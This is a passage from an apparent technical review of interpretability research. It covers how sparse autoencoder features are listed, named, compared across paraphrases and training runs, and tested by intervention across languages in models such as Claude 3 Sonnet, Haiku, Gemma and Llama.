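For free association, the overlap peaked at 0.18, at k = 5. A model's choices therefore give some information about its activations, but on average only one of the five nearest words by activation was also among the five nearest by forced choice.

The other models reproduced about half of the activation neighbours, so randomness in those neighbours is not the main reason for this. Some of that agreement might come from properties that matter little in an association task, such as how common a word is. The tasks also measure activations imperfectly. Free responses are spread over so many words that two related cues may share few of them. Schiekiera and colleagues give this as the reason for the weaker results on the free-response task.

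The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would choose the same neighbours. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes one source of human data, the Small World of Words collection, in which people gave three responses to each cue. It has about 12,000 cues, each presented 100 times.

*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons of human and model associations, which found that models gave less varied responses than people did. The frequency of model associations also predicted people's reaction times less well than the frequency of human associations did. But relatedness scores calculated from whole networks of model associations matched human judgements nearly as well as scores from human networks.

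These results cannot be combined with the overlap of 0.20 to estimate how well activations match human associations, because the neighbours that a model's choices share with its activations may not be the ones that its choices share with people's choices. One direct test would be to build neighbour lists from the human responses and measure their overlap with the activation neighbours of the same words.

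## Reading an activation through its active features and their neighbours

A researcher can describe an activation with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of comparing it with stored sentences. People often confuse two ways of doing this. Listing the active features shows which dictionary entries the SAE uses to rebuild a particular activation. Looking up a feature's neighbours shows which other entries have similar decoder vectors, and requires no input text.

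The list of active features comes from the SAE's encoder, and the neighbours come from its decoder vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair, with one part that reads from the activation and one that writes to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how a Top-k SAE can learn a decoder vector in the right direction for some property while the matching encoder entry is almost never among the k strongest. Such a feature would appear in a search for neighbours but hardly ever in a list of active features.

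### Listing the active features

Templeton and colleagues used a short procedure to find out which concepts had features in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet:

1. Give the model a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Run the activation at the final token through the SAE.
3. Keep the five strongest features.
4. Have Claude describe what each of the five responds to, based on texts that activate it.
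5. Have a person judge whether any description specifically names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

The last step depends on small differences in wording. A description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that mentioned these physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely passed.

The five strongest features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" show what such a list looks like. In order of strength, they respond to:

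1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
5. names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The list includes features for the object, its name and its category. A sentence about another famous bridge would probably share some of these features but not the strongest one.

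### A sadness feature without the word "sad"

How strongly a feature activates is not always a good guide to what matters in a text. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked at what made it continue with "sad" rather than "happy". A feature for wanting to be alone was active from the word "alone" onwards. A sadness feature, which usually responds to descriptions of crying and grief, was active on "John feels", although the prompt contains no word for sadness.

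The sadness feature was not among the strongest. Several of the features with the highest average strength responded to the marker at the start of the text. Leaving those aside, the top three were the feature for wanting to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone". Templeton and colleagues found the sadness feature through attribution, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to a choice between two continuations:

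attribution of feature i = fᵢ(x) (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The gradient g is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the model's probability of "sad" relative to "happy". Even a strong feature scores close to zero if its decoder vector is nearly at a right angle to g.

The researchers chose the two words, so their search favoured features related to mood. The feature's activity on "John feels" does not depend on that choice, but it is still ambiguous. The feature could represent John's state of mind, or it could be helping to predict "sad", a likely next word, like the neuron that contributes "John" to texts about a Gospel and a password cracker.

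A harder prompt required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Lakers, ranked 70th by strength, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a list of the five strongest features can leave out the ones the model relies on.

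They also made the lists more useful by keeping features that were active on every prompt about a subject and discarding those that were also active on unrelated prompts. This helped most with images, because some features were strongly active on many images regardless of content.

### The neighbourhood of a feature

To find a feature's neighbours, a researcher calculates the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and every other decoder vector, then reads the descriptions of the closest ones. Templeton and colleagues explored three neighbourhoods in detail, using features from all three dictionaries.

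The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all at least partly in California, were farther away. Features at greater distances had a more abstract connection to the bridge, and included tourist destinations such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland.

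The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had clearer clusters. One was about people with weakened immune systems. Moving away from it in one direction led to features for particular diseases, then immune responses, then the organs involved. Moving in another direction led to features for microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and for techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster was about legal and social immunity, which shares little with medical immunity except the word and the general idea of protection. Distance between decoder vectors may therefore reflect wording as well as meaning.

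The themes of the features around one for inner conflict blended into one another. Features for balancing trade-offs were close to features for opposing principles and legal conflict, and farther from those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

These are three selected examples, and Templeton and colleagues do not report how often a random feature has neighbours that make sense. Michaud and colleagues found that, in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was usually much higher than for random directions, but few pairs were nearly identical.

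A feature can also have sensible neighbours without being accurate. In the small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists, even poorly recovered words formed meaningful clusters. Medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had a group within a larger region for science. The networks could place a rare word near related ones by using directions shared by those words, without storing much about the rare word itself. Neighbours can therefore suggest a feature's general subject when its exact meaning is uncertain.

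### Splitting and missing features

A feature's closest neighbours may be parts of what a smaller dictionary would treat as one feature. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is one reason overlap between related texts can fall as the dictionary grows.

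Related features do not always have distinct meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five coffee-related features, using ten words chosen to fit each feature's description. Each feature was generally no more active on its own words than on the other features' words, so the descriptions did not distinguish the five. The SAE may have split one continuous feature into many entries, as SAEs did in the circle experiment described earlier. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that researchers should read such entries as a group, and a list of neighbours is one way to find the group.

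Larger dictionaries also contain features for concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger Claude dictionaries, but not the smallest, had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their procedure kept only the five strongest features for each prompt, so it would have missed any borough feature that ranked lower.

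How often a concept occurs in text largely determines whether it has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

A feature is live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. The threshold was therefore a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live features.

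A model can have a concept, and the SAE can capture it, even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. A search of the feature descriptions for "New York City" would then find nothing.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

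Both lookups rely on the names researchers give to features, which are usually based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly. To test whether the names were accurate, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts for each of four features, from 0 (unrelated to the name) to 3 (clearly identified by the name). Texts that strongly activated a feature matched its name well, but texts that activated it weakly often did not.

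Critics objected that weak activations are much more common than strong ones. In a typical case where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active, the text was irrelevant to the bridge, according to the researchers' own ratings. The name would then fit the feature's strongest activations but not most of the others.

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this and suggested several possible reasons. A feature's strength might represent how confident the model is that a concept is present. The feature might respond weakly to related things, as the bridge feature seemed to do with other San Francisco landmarks. Interference from overlapping directions or a badly separated dictionary could cause some weak activations. The feature's name could also be slightly wrong. They added that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.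 Setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

The reply is reasonable when a researcher reads the five strongest features on a token. It is less reasonable for intersection over union, which gives a barely active feature the same weight as a strong one. Two texts could then score as similar because of features whose names describe neither of them.

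Automatic descriptions can also be wrong about strong activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that the public database Neuronpedia describes as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature. Another feature's description was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Liu and Deng propose describing features without example texts. They take the dot product of a feature's encoder template with every token's input vector to see which tokens might activate the feature. They also take the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with every token's output vector to see which tokens it makes more likely. This is another nearest-neighbour lookup, with tokens as the neighbours. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the closest output tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

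The method gives clear results for only some features. With the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last one. Input tokens showed the reverse pattern. In that model's middle layers, where the representations of paraphrases and translations are most alike, many features don't correspond to particular input or output tokens.

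### Whether a feature responds to everything its name covers

A feature's name can fit every text that activates it and still be too broad, because the feature may stay inactive on other texts about the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and made only a basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average strength of any feature in every example. The sentences share almost no wording, though some spell out the sound of the English name. This is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge across languages, but it covers only one famous landmark.

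In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) made the first large measurement of how reliably features activate on similar texts. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, but no description of the feature, and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They tested features from a dictionary of about 1 million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had good automatic descriptions. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

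In these cases the new texts were usually good matches. Raters who did not know each text's source judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. However, most features with good descriptions passed the test, and these cases made up only 82 of 1,347, or 6%. The share might be higher across the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size.

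Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to 1 million features. One known cause is absorption. A dictionary might have a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. Because training rewards using few features, the SAE can learn to leave the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. A text about algebra and one about geometry would then not share the mathematics feature.

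### Why common features swamp comparisons

The opposite problem comes from features that are active on almost everything. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, measured how much these features affect comparisons. They used SAE features to match equivalent entries in different systems, such as terms in two databases or the same theorem in two proof languages. They averaged each entry's SAE features over its tokens and ranked the candidates by cosine similarity.

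In Gemma-2-9B, a feature described as "mathematical or programming notation" was active on 99% of tokens in a large collection of text. It was among the five largest contributors to the similarity score in 99% of the correct matches, including matches between words unrelated to mathematics. Across ten tasks, features active on more than 1% of tokens accounted for 56 to 91% of the similarity.

Yang and colleagues corrected this with inverse document frequency, an old method from text search that gives little weight to words found in most documents. If N is the number of entries in the collection and n the number on which a feature is active, they multiply its strength by

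log(N / (1 + n))

and use zero if the result is negative. In a collection of 1,000 entries, a feature active on all of them gets a weight of 0, one active on 99 gets 2.3, and one active on nine gets 4.6.

In an invented example, the query has strength 10 on a feature that is always active and 2 on a rare feature for fees. The correct match has strengths 3 and 2 on the same features. A wrong candidate has strength 10 on the common feature and 2 on a rare feature for weather. The query's cosine similarity is 0.92 with the correct match and 0.96 with the wrong one. Weighting by rarity removes the common feature, so the similarities become 1 and 0.

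In one of the real cases, the query was the Chinese word for "fee" and the correct match was the English phrase "fee for conference". The phrase ranked 13th by whole activations and 40th by unweighted features. The notation feature contributed 53% of the unweighted similarity. With weighting, the phrase ranked first, and a feature for fees and payments contributed 88% of the similarity. Across all ten tasks, weighting reduced the contribution of common features to between 0 and 6%.

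The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B as mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match. The score is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Task | Whole activations | Whole activations, main shared direction removed | Features, unweighted | Features, weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese terms to English | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
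| Russian terms to English | 0.644 | 0.751 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Arabic terms to English | 0.595 | 0.702 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

Without weighting, SAE features were much worse than whole activations at matching terms across languages. With weighting, they did better than whole activations, but hardly better than whole activations with the average subtracted and the main shared direction removed. Most of the gain on translations therefore seems to come from removing what all activations share, which does not require an SAE. On the theorems, only the weighted features did well. A random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than whole activations on every task, so the learned features matter too.

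Errors are easier to interpret here than with whole activations. A Chinese term meaning "has first name" wrongly matched "has name" because a feature for variable names in code contributed most to both scores. A feature's weight also depends on the collection, since a finance feature would be rare among biology terms but common in a bank's database.

Most of the studies of feature overlap described so far did not weight features by rarity. Their baselines of unrelated texts show how much overlap common features cause on average, but these features can still hide differences between particular pairs. However, weighting by rarity makes a comparison depend on rare features, which are less reliable.

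### Features lost under paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained Top-k SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and represented each text by its average activation. They called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5 to 5% of activations and common if it was active on at least half.

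In an SAE with 3,072 features and at most 32 active at once, rare features stayed active 65.0% of the time when the input was paraphrased. In a larger SAE, with 12,288 features and at most 128 active at once, this fell to 58.5%. Common features stayed active 99.8% of the time in the smaller SAE and 95.6% in the larger one.

Huang and colleagues then varied dictionary size and k, the limit on active features, separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the dictionary size changed it by only about 2 percentage points. Survival falls as k rises because scores are more crowded further down the ranking. The scores just above and just below the cutoff were less than 0.01 apart in 10% of examples when k was 32 and in 54% when k was 128. When the scores are this close, a small change in wording can push one feature out and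 let another in.

In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last active place, and was only 0.022 above the cutoff. On the paraphrase, it fell to 155th and became inactive. In general, the features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues partly repaired the problem by adding a penalty during training. The penalty applied when a feature active on a text scored, on the paraphrase, below or not far enough above the best features excluded from the paraphrase's list. On new texts, rare features then survived 55.5% of the time, up from 46.7%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where rare features already survived 93% of the time. The penalty did not help in Gemma-2-9B.

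Some of these losses may be correct. A feature for a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word, and many SAE features depend more on the word than on its sense. Averaging the activations is another limitation, because the SAEs learned mainly from single-token activations. But the cases near the cutoff show that two lists of active features can differ when the activations have hardly changed. Reporting each feature's distance from the cutoff would help identify those cases.

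### Features that change between training runs

A feature can also disappear when researchers train the SAE again. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two features counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

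The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. They also tended to respond to the form of a text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

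Unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. Each pair can be combined to produce the other, but the SAEs would list different features for the same activation. In such a region, it is safer to interpret a group of neighbouring features than a single one.

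In Top-k SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbours were more likely to recur in other runs than isolated ones. Their paper, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measures crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded features to be the least stable, because an SAE could divide a crowded region in many ways.

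To measure how well a statistic predicts stability, Lim and colleagues used the probability that a random stable feature scores higher on it than a random unstable one. A statistic with no predictive value would give 0.5. Crowding alone gave 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. Six statistics combined, all from a single training run, gave 0.869.

Crowding and stability both depend on angles between decoder vectors, so the result could have been circular. A crowded feature might match some nearby direction in the other SAE without being the same feature. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted anything.

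In a neighbour lookup, a feature with several close neighbours is therefore more likely to be reproducible. The result comes from small models, and every run read the training data in the same order, which probably made the runs more alike. Stability also depended strongly on k. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

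### Distortion by very large activations

The large entries that can make cosine similarity useless also affect SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, where one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the activation variance because a few tokens had enormous values along it.

An SAE can rebuild a large value along one direction in many ways. In two dimensions, the vector (10, 0) could be one feature in the direction (1, 0) with strength 10, or two features in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, whose vertical parts cancel. Training a Top-k SAE favours neither solution as long as both fit within the limit of k active features. Delisle and Tan found that each training run used its own set of such partial features, 38 to 106 of them in each SAE they examined. On tokens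 with very large activations, these made up about 63 of the 64 active features in three of the models. A list of active features on such a token would therefore mostly show how that SAE happened to rebuild one direction.

The partial features also look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Removing one partial feature makes predictions much worse because the remaining ones no longer cancel properly.

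The same direction can hide a poor reconstruction. If it accounts for 99% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance would still explain 99.67% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, where most of the information about a text's content would be.

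Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving the partial features out of the ranking worked about as well, and these were less than 4% of the live features.

The type of SAE also matters. In the example above, the single feature has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 12.5, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. ReLU SAEs with this penalty shared 95 to 100% of their top 50 features across runs. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries are of this type, which suggests that they had less of this problem, although Delisle and Tan did not test them.

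The public dictionaries that Yang and colleagues used, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were hardly affected. For Qwen Scope, the unexplained share of variance was typically about 99 times higher outside the main direction than overall, but the difference almost vanished when Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Removing the direction still did not make whole dictionaries reproducible, since only 44 to 68% of all features recurred in another run.

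## Whether shared features do the same work in different inputs

If two texts activate the same feature, their activations share a direction. The effect of that direction depends on later layers, which also respond to the rest of each activation. Overlap scores and nearest-neighbour lookups, including LatentLens, use only activations, so they can't show whether a shared feature has the same effect in both texts. Researchers test this by changing the feature while the model runs. They have found some features with similar effects across languages, but also many that are active in every language and have little effect, or effects that differ between languages.

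### One feature with two uses

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for adding 4 and 5 are active, and by default they make "9" a more likely output. That would be right for "4 + 5 =", but here 9 is only an intermediate result. Other features respond to expressions that multiply a sum by another number. When these are active too, the addition features also help the model calculate 3 × 9.

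Two invented neurons show how this can work. Let s be the strength of the addition feature and m the strength of the feature for multiplying a sum:

output "9": ReLU(s − m)

use 9 in a multiplication: ReLU(s + m − 1)

If s = 1 and m = 0, the results are 1 and 0. If s = 1 and m = 1, they are 0 and 1. The addition feature is equally strong in both cases, so any overlap score would count it as shared, even though its effect differs. The details in Haiku are less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that makes the output "9" less likely when 9 is an intermediate result, but its influence was weak.

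A model can also use a feature in the same way on very different texts. In Haiku, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active both on "36+59" and on the unfinished citation "Polymer, 36, 837, 1". The citation's year is 1995, which is the volume number, 36, plus 1959, the year before the journal began. Haiku originally gave the continuation "995" a probability of 98.6%. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, "998" became the most likely continuation, at 67%. The feature therefore contributed the last digit of a sum in a text that contains no explicit addition.

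Researchers can remove a feature by setting it to zero (ablation), raise its strength (amplification or steering), or swap it for features from another input. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives working definitions for interpreting the results. Features are sufficient if activating them improves the behaviour, necessary if suppressing them makes it worse, and specific if comparable random features don't have the same effect. Researchers need to test a feature's effect in both inputs to show that it has the same function in each.

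### Changing one part of a question at a time

In the best-known test of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. The model continued the prompts with "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big".

They found the relevant features with a cross-layer transcoder that had 30 million features, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes of this graph are mostly active features, and its links estimate how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. They then pruned each graph to its most influential parts. The graphs suggested that Haiku processes the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the output language separately. To check, they changed each part in the model itself:

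1. For the operation, they suppressed the antonym features at the last token and added synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "'.
2. For the operand, they suppressed features for size at the word "small", "petit" or its Chinese equivalent, and added features for heat from an English prompt about "hot".
3. For the language, they suppressed the early features that identify the prompt's language and added those for another language.

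The table gives the strengths as multiples of the features' normal activations:

| Part changed | Old features | New features | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | large | grand | "big" in Chinese |
| operation | −5 | 6 | little | minuscule | "tiny" in Chinese |
| operand | −0.5 | 1.5 | cold | froid | "cold" in Chinese |
| language | −5 | 6 | "big" in Chinese | big | grand |

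The new operation and operand features came from English prompts, but the model answered in the language of each prompt. If the features had only made particular English words more likely, the French and Chinese prompts would have produced English words. This is good evidence that the model can use the same features in all three languages to find a synonym or represent the idea of heat.

The evidence is weaker for the operation than for the operand, because adding the synonym features at their normal strength did not change the answer in any of the three languages. The intervention used six times that strength, and the answer switched at about four times. The switching point was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have a similar influence in each. One likely reason normal strength was not enough is that the graphs were incomplete. The antonym features seem to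 affect the answer by changing attention patterns, which the method could not trace.

A feature can also be active in all three languages but matter much in only some of them. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Anthropic's overlap test with translated paragraphs counted active features, so it could not detect this difference. Pruning may exaggerate the difference, because a feature just below the cutoff in one graph counts as missing.

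Features that matter in every language can affect some languages more than others. The multilingual features for outputting "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words than on their translations, which relied more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual but its default output is English.

Three other questions were about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In the graphs for these questions, important features that were active in English, French and Chinese made up only 0.8 to 2.6% of the nodes, but 10 to 58% of the paths passed through them. Shared features can therefore be involved in much of the calculation, though the amount varies widely.

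The synonym and antonym features also show that neighbour lookups can miss differences in function. The features have opposite functions, but the dot products between their encoder vectors were all positive, and even the lowest dot product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative. A researcher who found an antonym feature close to a synonym feature could correctly conclude that both concern relations between words and still be wrong about what they do.

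### A diagnosis that the prompt does not name

Features can also have the same effect whether a text names a concept or only implies it. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The prompt requested one other symptom to ask about, and the model's most likely answer was visual disturbances.

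These are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The prompt never uses the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. According to the attribution graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features.

The researchers then set the preeclampsia features to −2 times their normal strength. Most of the features for related symptoms, such as protein in the urine, became inactive, while those for gallbladder and bile duct disorders hardly changed. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite and explained that the patient might have gallbladder disease. The preeclampsia features had therefore influenced the original answer, and a list of active features would have revealed the diagnosis before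 the model named it.

This was one case with textbook symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their examples don't show how often a model works this way.

### Removing shared grammatical features

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues tested many more languages in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). They trained simple classifiers on middle-layer activations from Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, each to detect one grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, in one of 23 languages. For each classifier, they found the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced its decisions. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

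Brinkmann and colleagues then removed only the multilingual features, those influential in at least two languages. The Llama-3 classifiers' performance fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the effect.

So the classifiers for different languages depended on the same features. Some loss was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the classifiers. The classifiers are also not part of the model, so they may detect information the model doesn't use when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had less effect on the model's output.

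They therefore also changed single features while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change a property of the translation, such as its tense from present to past, usually without affecting other properties. For some properties, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language, and some translations became nonsense. A feature that needs a different strength in each language may have the same general function in all of them, but its influence differs between them.

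### Features that recur but have little effect

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to make a model start translating. They looked for these features in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B each had 22 features that were frequently active in all four settings.

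The researchers doubled each feature's strength and, separately, set it to zero, then measured the change in COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. In Gemma 2, doubling one feature in layer 10 raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Gemma 3 had a similar feature in layer 20. Both features worked in nearly all 23 combinations of languages and instructions.

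The Gemma 2 feature mainly affected whether the model translated at all. When asked to translate from English to Chinese, the model failed to produce a translation 36% of the time. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22%, and removing the feature raised it to 53%, with failures such as describing the text instead of translating it. Doubling the feature made little difference to summarising texts or finding names in them, so its effect was specific to translation.

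Most of the other recurring features had small or inconsistent effects. One feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 was active in both English-to-Chinese and Chinese-to-English tasks, but removing it lowered the English-to-Chinese score by 8.8 points and raised the Chinese-to-English score by 3.0.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only one of the 22 features in each model transfers between languages, but that count depends on requiring large effects in both directions. In Gemma 3, six other features had the expected effects in all four settings, though these were generally smaller. Removing a feature in layer 12 lowered the scores by 10 to 20 points, more than removing the chosen feature did. The model depends on this layer 12 feature in all four settings, although doubling it also lowered the scores instead of raising them. The researchers tested each feature separately, so features with little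 effect alone could still matter together.

### Swapping a feature's values between languages

Bogdanov and Huang asked a stricter question about the school maths problems described earlier. If a feature is active in two languages, can the model use its strength from one language in the other? They call such features functionally interchangeable. Suppose x is an activation from the model's solution in one language, y is an activation from its solution to the same problem in another, and S is the set of features active in both. The swap changes x to

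x′ = x + Σ_{i∈S} (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

This replaces the strengths of the shared features and leaves everything else in x unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities at the end of its reasoning before the swap (p) and after it (q), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

The sum runs over all tokens v, and D is zero if the swap changes nothing. The researchers subtracted the result for swaps within one language, then divided by the number of shared features to get the average disruption per feature.

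In Gemma-3-4B, where languages shared nearly all active features, swapping those features' values between languages changed the most likely next token in 18 to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, where languages shared very few, swaps changed the token in 9 to 18% of cases. A swap in Gemma changed far more features, so disruption per feature is a fairer comparison. It was 0.009 to 0.026 in Gemma and 0.004 to 0.018 in Llama, so Gemma's much higher overlap did not make its individual features more interchangeable.

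With the second kind of autoencoder, which is trained to use similar features for the same problem, making features more alike across languages also did not reliably make them interchangeable. This autoencoder made the representations of different languages more alike at nearly every layer, but it reduced the disruption per feature at only 39 of the 78 layers tested. The disruption fell at all 25 layers in the two Qwen models and at none of the 16 in Gemma.

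The swapped values carried some information about the problem. In 12 of 14 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language caused less disruption than values from a different problem. But the most consistently shared features mainly marked the ends of sentences or the move from reasoning to the answer, so the experiment provides less evidence about the mathematical steps.

Swapping a feature's values between languages can disrupt the output even when the feature does the same work in both. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in English and 5 in Russian, and later layers subtract 1 from it in English and 4 in Russian. The result is 1 in both languages, but swapping the values gives 4 in English and −2 in Russian. A swap can also fail because the two solutions are at different steps, since Bogdanov and Huang matched tokens only by their distance from the end of the reasoning. Even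 if a swap changes the next token, the final answer may still be right. The study is stronger evidence that overlap can't predict whether feature values are interchangeable than it is that the languages use separate mechanisms.

### What strong interventions can and cannot establish

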